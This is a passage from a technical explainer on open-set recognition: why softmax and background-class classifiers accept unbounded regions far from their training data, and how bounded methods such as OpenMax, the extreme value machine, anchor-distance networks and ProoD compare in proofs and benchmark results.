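Moving a distance t from φ in the direction u changes the lead of class k over class j by t(w_k − w_j) · u, which is never negative. Class k therefore keeps winning however large t becomes, so its region is unbounded. The region also has infinite volume, because class k wins throughout a small ball around φ and still wins there when the whole ball is moved any distance along u. A class that wins somewhere can have a bounded region only if its weight vector is strictly inside the hull.

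Unless all K + 1 weight vectors are equal, their hull has at least two corners. The background class has only one weight vector, so at least one corner belongs only to known classes. For some direction u, the weight vector at that corner has a larger dot product with u than every different weight vector. Its class's score lead over background therefore grows without limit along u, and a known class wins far enough out. If two known classes share the corner, the one with the larger constant wins. The winning class has an unbounded region, so the open space risk is infinite.

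If all the weight vectors were equal, the proof would not apply, but the classifier would then give every input the same label.

The result is even stronger for a typical digit classifier, which has eleven weight vectors in a 512-dimensional space. The convex hull of these vectors has no interior, so every class that is predicted anywhere is predicted over an unbounded region. The gaps between the eleven logits depend on only ten differences between weight vectors. The feature vector can therefore move any distance in at least 502 independent directions without changing any probability.

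Several background outputs could in principle occupy all the corners and enclose the known classes. With 512 features, this would take at least 513 background outputs in suitable positions, and ordinary training does not require them to be there.

### An example with two features

In a network with two features, two known classes and no bias terms, the known classes could have weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and background could have (0, s), where s is positive. The logits at the point (x, y) are then x, −x and sy. Background has the largest logit where sy > |x|, which is a wedge that opens upward.

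All the boundaries pass through the origin, so the fraction of the plane assigned to each output equals the fraction of directions assigned to it. For the background class, this fraction is arctan(s)/π.

| s | Directions won by background | Directions won by the known classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% |

Increasing s widens the wedge, but the known classes always cover at least half of the directions, because wherever y is negative, the background logit is negative and either x or −x is at least zero.

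Now suppose the examples of the first known class lie around (5, 0), those of the second around (−5, 0), and the negatives around (0, 5). With s = 1, the network labels all three groups correctly. The point (10, −10) is far from every group, but its logits are 10, −10 and −10, so the network gives the first known class a probability of 0.999999996.

To calculate the open space risk, let the space near the known examples be two discs of radius 2, one around each group, with a combined area of 8π. Within a distance of 10 from the origin, the known classes accept an area of 75π, so the accepted open space is 8.4 times as large as the accepted space near the examples. This ratio rises to 937 within a distance of 100 and to about 94,000 within 1,000.

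Neither a threshold nor a larger constant in the background logit solves this. If the network accepts a label only when its probability is at least 0.9, the boundaries of the accepted regions move inward by a limited distance, and the known classes still cover 75% of the directions. If we added 25 to the background logit, the network would reject (10, −10), but it would also reject the known examples at (5, 0), where the background logit would be 25 and the known class's logit only 5. It would still accept (100, −100).

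Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier with a rejection rule does not necessarily control open space risk. Their two examples are rejecting inputs close to the boundary of a linear support vector machine and thresholding the outputs of a convolutional network, the usual type of image classifier. The inputs that create this risk are far from the boundary, where the classifier is most confident.

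### Features that cannot be negative

In the proof, the feature vector can move in any direction, but many networks apply ReLU just before the last layer, so their features are never negative. Such a network could not produce features in three quarters of the example's plane, including the point (10, −10).

With such features, a single background output can confine the known classes to a bounded region. For example, the known classes could have weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and background could have (2, 2) with a constant of −10. The logits at (4, 0) are then 4, 0 and −2, so the first known class wins. At (20, 0) they are 20, 0 and 30, so background wins. A known class can win at (x, y) only if x + 2y or 2x + y is below 10, and either condition limits both features.

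This works because background has a larger weight than either known class on each feature, so any large enough increase in the features gives background the highest score. Apart from ties, the condition is also necessary. If a known class has a larger weight than background on even one feature, increasing that feature alone will eventually give some known class the highest score. In a digit reader with 512 features, background would need the larger weight in 5,120 comparisons, one per feature for each of the ten digits.

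Ordinary training does little to push the network to meet all of these conditions. If a feature detects the lower loop of an 8, the network reduces its loss by giving that feature a larger weight for 8 than for background. For the background region to enclose the known classes, a strong enough response from the same feature would have to count as evidence against every digit, including 8.

Developers can impose the condition by restricting a network's weights. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) train a separate network to estimate whether an input belongs to the known data. They write each weight in its last layer as −e^h, which is negative for any h, so larger features can only lower the estimate. The network that distinguishes the known classes has no such restriction.

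Measurements of feature length also suggest that ordinary training tends to give known inputs longer feature vectors than unknown ones. In the ordinary digit network of Dhamija and colleagues, the feature vectors of digits were on average about three times as long as those of Devanagari characters. An enclosing background class requires the opposite, with known inputs at modest lengths and background inputs at greater lengths. Adding a background class does not obviously reverse the tendency, since a longer feature vector makes it easier to give a known example a high probability.

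### ReLU networks far from the training data

The theorem by Hein and colleagues is about the inputs themselves, rather than the feature space discussed so far, and it also applies to a network with a background output.

In a ReLU network, which is linear within each of finitely many regions, an input x multiplied by a growing factor α eventually stays inside one region. This is because the regions are convex, and a straight path cannot return to a convex region after leaving it. Inside the last region, the logit of output k is

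$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for the region. The output with the largest value of v_k · x eventually wins, and its probability approaches 1.

If no two outputs have identical vectors v_k in the same region, outputs can tie for the largest value only along a vanishing share of directions. Hein and colleagues consider identical vectors hardly imaginable in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

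The proof does not depend on what the outputs stand for, so it still applies when one of them is background. With K + 1 outputs, in almost every direction, the probability of one output approaches 1 as inputs move farther out. The network rejects distant inputs in that direction if that output is background, but if it is the output for 8, the network accepts them as 8s with near certainty. No threshold below 1 will then reject them all.

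Hein and colleagues conclude that neither adding a reject option to the classifier nor dividing all the logits by a constant can detect these inputs. This holds for rules that reject uncertain predictions, but a trained background output can itself have the largest logit, in principle in every direction.

Suppose a network takes a single number x as input, and a layer of two ReLU units computes the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x). With the enclosing weights from the example above, the known logits are these two features and the background logit is 2|x| − 10. A known class wins only when x is between −10 and 10, and everything further out is classified as background.

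So a ReLU network can bound the regions of the known classes, but the training loss does not require it to. Before training, the eleven outputs of a digit reader (ten digits plus background) have random weights from the same distribution, so each should score highest in about one eleventh of the directions. Training changes these shares only as a side effect of fitting the examples, all of which lie within a limited distance. It may extend the background region a long way without extending it in every direction.

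Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on four ordinary networks. They took random-noise images and multiplied the pixel values until the network's top probability reached 99.9%, repeating this 10,000 times for each network. The networks became almost certain without much scaling, at a median factor of 1.5 for the digit network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Because none of the networks had a background class, the test cannot show how often one would have received the highest probability.

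### Networks with normalisation layers

Many networks contain layers that rescale the features, and whether the theorem still applies depends on the type of layer. Batch normalisation uses averages over a batch of examples during training, but after training it normally uses fixed values. It then only multiplies each feature by one constant and adds another, so the network is still linear within each region and the theorem applies.

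Layer normalisation is different because it subtracts the mean of each input's own features and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling all the features leaves the result unchanged. With 512 features, the resulting vector always has a length of about 22.6, before any learned rescaling. If everything passes through such a layer on its way to the outputs, the logits cannot grow without limit.

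*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a bound on the output of networks trained to predict a number. The bound applies to infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained by gradient descent until the squared error stops falling. If such a network has at least one layer normalisation, its average output over random starting weights stays below a limit that depends on the training data, no matter how distant the input is. Without layer normalisation, the average output grows without limit for some training sets.

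The same difference appeared in small networks with two layers of 128 units. Outside the training range, ordinary networks continued the curve's local trend in a straight line, while the outputs of those with layer normalisation soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation layer made little difference.

The guarantee depends on which weights gradient descent finds. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that some other weights fit the training data equally well but can give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalisation.

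In a classifier with a background class, limiting the logits means that the top probability need not approach 1, but the limit may still be too high to help. If all eleven logits of a digit reader stay between −5 and 5, the top probability can be as high as 0.9995.

Bounded outputs do not imply a bounded accepted region. As α grows, the features entering the normalisation layer approach a fixed direction, so the logits after it approach fixed values. Unless there is a tie, the output that is highest at those values stays highest beyond some value of α. If it is the output for 8, the network accepts every input beyond that point as an 8, perhaps with a probability of 0.7 instead of nearly 1. Layer normalisation therefore removes the certainty that the theorem predicts, but it can leave the open space risk infinite. A threshold above 0.7 would reject all of those inputs, which no threshold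 below 1 could do in the ReLU network.

### The objection that pixel values are bounded

If pixel values range from 0 for black to 1 for white, every 28 by 28 pixel MNIST image is a point in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The cube has a volume of 1, so the known classes cannot accept an infinite volume of images.

Jafarzadeh and colleagues argue more generally that if the inputs are bounded and the network consists of finitely many bounded operations, each feature has a minimum and a maximum value. A classifier can keep the volume it accepts finite by rejecting any feature vector outside those ranges. They conclude that one can generally claim bounded open space risk for any algorithm that uses such features, and they drop this requirement from their own definitions.

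The argument is correct, but the extra rule never rejects an image because its ranges include the features of every possible image. The classifier therefore makes the same decisions as before. For images, requiring a finite risk rules out no classifier, so a useful comparison must be based on the size of the risk.

It can be enormous. MNIST has 60,000 training images. Draw a ball of radius 1 around each, which is the distance covered by changing one pixel from black to white or all 784 pixels by 0.036. A ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of

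$$\frac{\pi^{392}}{392!} \approx 7 \times 10^{-654}$$

The 60,000 balls together fill at most about 10⁻⁶⁴⁸ of the cube, even if none of them overlap. If the known classes accept only a millionth of the cube, the accepted open space is more than 10⁶⁴¹ times as large as the accepted space near the examples.

A larger radius does not change the conclusion much. Balls of radius 5 would fill at most about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube. For comparison, an image of random pixel values is typically about 16 away from any image with only black and white pixels.

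We can't infer much from these figures about how often a scanner will make mistakes, because nearly all of the cube is random noise, which a working scanner never produces. A network could accept most of the cube and still reject every letter, or reject nearly all of it and still accept every "B". Jafarzadeh and colleagues cite a suggestion that, in deep networks, overlap between the features of known and unknown inputs is at least as big a problem as unknown inputs that lie far from the known ones.

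The distant part of the cube matters more when someone is trying to deceive the classifier. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) concedes that a network's outputs may be bounded in theory, but considers "fooling images" convincing evidence that softmax cannot manage open space risk. A network labels these images with high confidence even though people cannot recognise anything in them, and their pixels are all within the permitted range.

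Hein and colleagues found such images without a very sophisticated search. They set every pixel value above 1 in their multiplied noise images to 1, which made the images valid again. The ordinary networks still gave between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images a top probability above 0.95.

The objection also applies only to inputs with fixed limits. Laboratory results or sales figures may have no natural maximum. Even a sensor with a fixed range can produce values beyond those in the training data. Ziomek and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose camera records brighter scenes than any in the training data.

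### Confident errors close to noise images

Most of the cube is noise, so developers might try to cover it by using noise images as negatives. Hein and colleagues tested this with networks that have outputs only for the known classes. They trained the networks to lower their highest probability on noise. Ideally, a network trained this way gives all known classes equal probability on noise, which is also the ideal result of outlier exposure.

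They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values at random. They then blurred the images and stretched their contrast to the full range. Half of the images in each training step were noise.

The test started with new noise images and searched around each one for the image with the highest top probability. The search took 200 steps and could change each pixel by up to 0.3. A second training method ran a 40-step search during training and used the images it found as negatives. The table gives the average top probability, which ideally would be 0.10 with ten known classes and 0.01 with a hundred.

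| Known data | Test images | Ordinary training | Training on noise | Training on the worst images near noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | noise | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| MNIST digits | worst nearby | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| house numbers | noise | 0.720 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| house numbers | worst nearby | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 | worst nearby | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
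| CIFAR-100 | noise | 0.614 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 | worst nearby | 0.999 or higher | 0.985 | 0.013 |

After training on noise, all four networks handled new noise images perfectly. But for all but the digit network, the search still found images close to the noise that received an average top probability of about 0.95 or more. On CIFAR-10, the images from the search scored higher than most real photographs of the known classes, with an AUROC of 0.032. The noise images that Hein and colleagues show after such a search look nothing like the known classes.

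A change of up to 0.3 per pixel is large enough to see, but these images show that the network had learned to recognise the kind of noise it was trained on without learning to assign low confidence to everything around it. The cube is so large that even millions of noise images leave most of it without a nearby example. A background class trained on the same noise would have the same problem, although the experiment did not include one.

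Training on the worst nearby images worked much better, but it did not remove the problem described by the theorem. When Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of noise images and let them exceed the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network still reached a top probability of 99.9%, although the median factor needed to reach it rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100, the factor stayed at 9.9. When they brought the pixel values back into range, the house-number network still gave 50.2% of the images a top probability above 95%, compared with at most 3.4% for the other three networks.

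Networks trained on other negatives have a similar weakness. Meinke and Hein reported that the leading detection methods of 2019 failed when tested on the worst case near an unknown image, meaning the nearby image that the network most confidently assigned to a known class. In 2021, Meinke and colleagues defeated two published defences against such searches by adapting the search to each defence.

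Reducing confidence near noise also did little to help detect unknown photographs that resemble the known ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, training on the images near noise that received the highest confidence raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.850 to 0.981. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like the known classes, the AUROC went from 0.856 to 0.852.

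## Ways to bound the accepted space

Developers can guarantee a bounded accepted region by giving each known class a score that must fall with distance from that class, whereas training on negatives does not force a network to reject inputs far from all its training examples. The guarantee often applies only to the feature vectors inside the network, and it is little indication of how well the system rejects realistic unknowns.

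### A score that falls in every direction

Suppose a digit reader has one training example of an 8, with feature vector μ. It scores a new input with feature vector φ by

$$s(\varphi) = e^{-\gamma \lVert \varphi - \mu \rVert^2}$$

The score is 1 at μ and falls toward 0 in every direction, like a bell curve. If the reader accepts an input only when the score is at least δ, the accepted region is a ball around μ with radius √(log(1/δ)/γ), which is finite for any δ above zero. With γ = 0.5, the radius is 2.15 at δ = 0.1 and only 3.72 at δ = 0.001.

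With many training examples, using the highest of their scores makes the accepted region a finite union of balls. Adding the scores also bounds the region, because a sum of N scores can reach the threshold δ only if at least one score reaches δ/N, so an accepted input must still be near some example.

Researchers call such a score a compact abating probability. It is "abating" because it falls with distance, and "compact" because thresholding it leaves a bounded accepted region. Cho and Choo (2022), in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, trace the idea to work by Scheirer and colleagues on support vector machines.

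The threshold has to be applied to the scores before any normalisation. In the earlier example with two features, the known examples lay around (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and the network accepted the distant point (10, −10). A bell curve centred on each group, with γ = 0.5, gives that point scores of about 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻⁷¹, so any reasonable threshold rejects it. But dividing each score by their sum, as softmax does, again gives the first class a probability of almost exactly 1.

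### Radial basis function networks

A radial basis function network builds its logits from bell curves centred on the training examples x₁ to x_N:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Far from all the examples, every logit approaches 0 and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights a, and let A be the largest of these totals. If

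$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\!\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. The proof is short. Two logits can differ by at most A e^(−γr²), and the condition limits this difference to log(1 + Kε), which is too small to move any probability by more than ε.

With ten classes, γ = 1, A = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Raising A to 10,000 increases it only to 3.40. A threshold above 1/K + ε therefore leaves a finite accepted region in the space of x, which can be the image space itself.

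If this network has a background class, all K + 1 outputs approach the same probability for inputs far from the training data, and tiny differences determine which is largest. Adding a positive constant to the background logit makes background the most probable class there, because the known logits approach 0 while the background logit approaches the constant. As shown earlier, a constant cannot do this in an ordinary linear layer.

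Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem. Ziomek and colleagues' 2025 theorem on layer normalisation limits the size of a network's output, but this does not by itself limit the region the network accepts.

### Support vector machines with a negative constant

A support vector machine can also use bell curves instead of a flat boundary. It then accepts x as a member of a class if

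$$\sum_i y_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b > 0$$

where y_i is 1 for examples of the class and −1 for all others, and the weights a_i are never negative. Far from the examples, the sum vanishes and only b remains. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, use this to show that a negative b bounds the accepted region and a positive b leaves it unbounded. If b is exactly zero, the result depends on the training data.

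With one known example of weight 2 and γ = 1, the classifier accepts inputs within a distance of 1.18 of that example if b is −0.5. If b is 0.5, it accepts everything, and adding negatives only cuts holes in an infinite accepted region.

Mendes Júnior and colleagues add a term λb to the training objective to push b below zero. They also discard any model whose b is not negative while searching for the best settings.

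Ordinary training often produces a negative b anyway. Most classifiers trained to separate one class from all the others had a negative b, compared with about half of those trained to separate pairs of classes. An informal explanation is that the other classes are more numerous and tend to surround the one being learned. In a two-dimensional example, a ring-shaped class with the other two classes inside it had a positive b. By the same reasoning, a varied pool of negatives on all sides of a known class should favour a bounded region in this type of classifier, although an ordinary last layer does not get this benefit.

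### OpenMax

OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* introduced, adds an unknown class to a finished network without retraining it. The preparation takes three steps:

1. Run the training examples through the network and keep those it labels correctly. For each class, average their vectors of K logits.
2. Measure the distance from each of these examples to its class average.
3. For each class, fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the paper's experiments). Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests this type of curve. The fitted curve F(d) is near 0 at ordinary distances and approaches 1 beyond the most distant training examples.

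For a new input, OpenMax takes the α classes with the highest logits. The class ranked i-th, whose average is at distance d_i from the input, keeps only a share ω_i of its logit, and the unknown class receives what the known classes lose:

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\, F_i(d_i), \qquad z_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_i z_i\,(1 - \omega_i)$$

Softmax then covers K + 1 logits. The system rejects the input if the unknown class wins or the highest probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm printed in the paper reverses the effect of distance, so the formula here follows its written explanation.)

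Suppose a classifier for the digits 8, 3 and 0 uses α = 3. Real 8s usually produce a fairly high logit for 3 and a low one for 0, while the letter "B" does the reverse. In both rows below, F is 1 for the second-ranked class.

| Input | Logits (8, 3, 0) | Softmax probability of 8 | F for class 8 | Revised logits (8, 3, 0, unknown) | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digit 8 | 10, 6, 2 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 9.7, 4.0, 2.0, 2.3 | 8, at 0.995 |
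| letter B | 10, 0, 6 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 3.7, 0.0, 4.0, 8.3 | unknown, at 0.98 |

According to the paper's theorem, a threshold on OpenMax's probabilities limits open space risk in the space of logits. The proof relies on F rising with distance, but the formulas also require positive logits, which the theorem doesn't mention. If all three logits are about −300 and every F is 1, the revised logits are −100, −200 and −300, and the unknown class gets −300. The top-ranked digit then gets a probability of almost 1, although the input is far from every class average. The same happens at −3,000, so the accepted region is unbounded in that direction.

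OpenMax can start from a network trained without negatives, but its developers recommend using a sample of unknown images to choose the final threshold, the number of distances for the Weibull fit, and α.

### The extreme value machine

OpenMax measures how far the members of a class spread from their average. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, instead measure how close other classes come. For each training example φ_i, they take half the distance to each of its nearest neighbours from other classes, where a boundary between the two would lie. They fit a Weibull distribution to these half-distances, with a scale λ_i and a shape κ_i, and use it to score new inputs:

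$$\Psi_i(\varphi) = \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert \varphi - \varphi_i \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

A class's score is the highest Ψ among its examples, and the system rejects the input if no class's score reaches a threshold δ. It therefore accepts any input within a ball of radius λ_i (log(1/δ))^(1/κ_i) around a training example i. With a scale λ_i of 2, a shape κ_i of 3 and a threshold δ of 0.5, the radius is 1.77. The training set is finite, so the total accepted volume in feature space is finite.

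Developers could include negatives as examples of another class, which would shrink the balls near them. Bisgin and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Without nearby negatives, an isolated class gets very large balls because the nearest other class is far away. The accepted region is still bounded, but it may be large enough to include unseen classes.

### A distance-based classifier trained on negatives

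Cho and Choo build the bound into a neural network, which they also train on negatives. Each known class has an anchor, a learned point in feature space, and the network chooses the class with the nearest anchor. It rejects the input if that anchor is farther away than a threshold. The accepted region therefore consists of balls of equal radius, one around each anchor, and has finite volume in feature space.

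Their loss has three parts. The first is ordinary cross-entropy on the known classes, with the negative squared distance to each anchor as the logit. The other two use a probability of inclusion, which is the chance that a real member of the class would be farther from the anchor than the input is. This probability is based on the assumption that each class follows a bell curve around its anchor with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension. With 128 features, it is 0.97 at a distance of 10, 0.5 at 11.3 and 0.009 at 13.

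The loss for a negative is −log(1 − P), where P is its probability of inclusion in the class with the nearest anchor. This loss is 3.4 at a distance of 10 and only 0.009 at 13, so training pushes negatives outside the balls and has little effect on them after that. For a known example that the network already labels correctly, the loss is −log P, which pulls the example inside.

Cho and Choo tested the method on held-out classes, first with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unseen, then with 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes as known and 180 as unseen. The negatives were ImageNet photographs from classes that were not in the tests. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five trials.

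| Method | Accepted region bounded in feature space | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| distance to anchors, no negatives | yes | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| outlier exposure | no | 0.923 | 0.771 |
| Objectosphere | no | 0.942 | 0.755 |
| distance to anchors, with negatives | yes | 0.948 | 0.785 |

The first and last rows have the same kind of bound, so the large difference between them comes from training on negatives. How the negatives were used also mattered more than the bound. When Cho and Choo replaced their loss for negatives with one adapted from an earlier anomaly detector, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.634, which is worse than with no negatives.

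The new method's lead over the unbounded methods is small and partly reflects tuning. Its results use the best weight for the background terms on each dataset, while the other methods use the settings from their official implementations. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.936, below Objectosphere's. With a different network, ResNet-18, outlier exposure scored slightly higher than the new method (0.950 versus 0.947).

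The distance-based classifier's advantage was much larger in one test on text. The known classes were topics of newsgroup posts, the negatives came from Wikipedia, and the unknown inputs were film reviews. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known posts, outlier exposure accepted 36.7% of the reviews and the distance-based classifier accepted 0.3%. On two other collections of unknown text, both methods accepted less than 2%.

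### ProoD and a guarantee for the inputs themselves

The guarantees for OpenMax, the extreme value machine and the anchors apply in the space where the method measures distance, usually that of a network's features or logits. ProoD, the system by Meinke and colleagues, offers one for the inputs. It combines a classifier for the known classes with a separate network, called a discriminator, that estimates the probability p(i|x) that an input belongs to the known data:

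$$p(k \mid x) = p(i \mid x)\; p(k \mid x, i) + \frac{1 - p(i \mid x)}{K}$$

Outlier exposure approximates this same mixture with a single network. If p(i|x) falls to 0, every class gets a probability of 1/K, however certain the classifier is.

The discriminator is a ReLU network, so the features entering its last layer are never negative, and every weight in that layer is negative. Meinke and colleagues prove that if an input moves outward along a straight line and at least one of these features keeps growing, the discriminator's raw score falls without limit and p(i|x) approaches 0. If at least one feature keeps growing in every direction, the accepted region is bounded for any threshold above 1/K. The discriminator divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and if the accepted part of any region were unbounded, it would contain an endless straight line along which the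 score never fell below the threshold.

Exceptions are possible in principle, because the discriminator's score stays at its highest value along any direction where all the last features are zero. Meinke and colleagues searched from 100 starting points for directions in which p(i|x) would stay high, and it fell to 0 every time. This supports the bound for the network they tested but does not prove that it has no exceptions.

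ProoD's second guarantee covers small changes to an unknown image. The method takes the range of values that each pixel could have after a change of up to 0.01 and calculates the resulting range for each layer in turn, which gives an upper limit on p(i|x) for all the altered images. With ten classes and a limit of 0.3, no known class can get a probability above 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Training on negatives lowers this limit rather than only p(i|x) at the original image.

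One experiment used nine types of animal from ImageNet as the known classes and the remaining ImageNet classes as negatives. The table gives AUROC for ordinary unknown photographs and for altered versions found by searching for those the model accepted most confidently.

| Method | Flowers | Flowers, altered | Aircraft | Aircraft, altered | Cars | Cars, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain classifier | 0.923 | 0.005 | 0.926 | 0.000 | 0.927 | 0.001 |
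| outlier exposure | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| ProoD | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.999 | 0.662 |

On ordinary photographs, ProoD and outlier exposure perform practically equally, and ProoD's accuracy on the animals was no lower. On altered photographs, outlier exposure fails almost completely, while ProoD does somewhat better than guessing. ProoD's calculated limits guarantee that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel can lower its AUROC below 0.575 for flowers, 0.674 for aircraft or 0.657 for cars. This protection comes from the limits around individual images, since such small changes keep an image close to the original. Meinke and colleagues also report that neither ProoD nor any other current method can guarantee a useful FPR95 against these changes.

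### Whether a bound improves rejection

In their 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues concede that Objectosphere outperformed OpenMax in tests, although Objectosphere's open space risk is unbounded. Mendes Júnior and colleagues found a similar mismatch between bounds and performance among support vector machines. Their own bounded method ranked first on most measures, but the extreme value machine, which is bounded, and PISVM, which is not guaranteed to be, followed closely.

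In its original test, OpenMax correctly handled about 3,450 more of 80,000 images than a threshold on softmax did. However, 15,000 of the 80,000 were fooling images of the kind described earlier. OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting these, so the overall gain overstates the improvement on ordinary unknown photographs.

Bisgin and colleagues applied OpenMax and the extreme value machine to the networks they had trained on the three ImageNet protocols. The table gives AUROC on unseen classes.

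| Protocol | Network training | Top probability | OpenMax | Extreme value machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | softmax, no negatives | 0.881 | 0.920 | 0.916 |
| 1 | background class | 0.888 | 0.915 | 0.865 |
| 1 | entropic loss | 0.966 | 0.954 | 0.919 |
| 2 | softmax, no negatives | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.820 |
| 2 | background class | 0.762 | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| 2 | entropic loss | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
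| 3 | softmax, no negatives | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.815 |
| 3 | background class | 0.810 | 0.813 | 0.817 |
| 3 | entropic loss | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.828 |

OpenMax improved on the top probability in six of the nine rows, and the extreme value machine did so in five. With a background class, OpenMax helped in all three protocols, though by only 0.003 in the third. With the entropic loss, the extreme value machine made every result worse. For the networks trained without negatives, using the highest logit gave a higher AUROC than either method in all three protocols, although it does not guarantee that the accepted space is bounded.

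Under strict limits on false acceptances, OpenMax helped more when the unseen classes were very different from the known ones. In protocol 1, where the known classes are dogs and the unseen ones are not animals, it raised the background-class network's correct classification rate from 36.5% to 55.5% at one false acceptance per 100 unseen images. The extreme value machine lowered the rate to 20.4%. In protocol 3, where the known and unseen classes are similar, OpenMax lowered the rate slightly, from 24.1% to 23.8%.

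Bisgin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to the distances each one uses. OpenMax needs only distances within a class, while the extreme value machine needs distances between classes. The researchers had also chosen the extreme value machine's settings using negatives, which differ from the unseen classes.

Neither set of results tests a bound, because both implementations measure cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two feature vectors. Suppose a class average is at (5, 0) and the system accepts cosine distances up to 0.1. It then accepts everything within about 26 degrees of that direction, a cone that extends to infinity. The point (100, 40) is 103 units away from the average but has a cosine distance of only 0.07. The original OpenMax experiments combined cosine distance with ordinary distance, which grows as a point moves farther out along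 the cone.

### Many inputs can have the same features

Even a small ball in feature space can contain the features of an unlimited range of inputs, because any property the network ignores can vary without moving the feature vector out of the ball. Mendes Júnior and colleagues reduced 1,024 network features to 100 before training on ImageNet. Their method bounds the accepted region in those 100 dimensions, but the original feature vector can still move any distance in the 924 directions that the reduction discards.

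*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* measures risk in logit space because fooling images are easier to recognise as outliers there. The paper also describes where this choice fails. An unlisted kind of shark can produce nearly the same logits as a listed one, so OpenMax may accept it. A threshold tight enough to reject it would also reject real examples of the listed shark.

ProoD's guarantee applies directly to the inputs, but it concerns inputs very far from the known data. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, ProoD's AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.774 for outlier exposure and 0.777 for a plain classifier.
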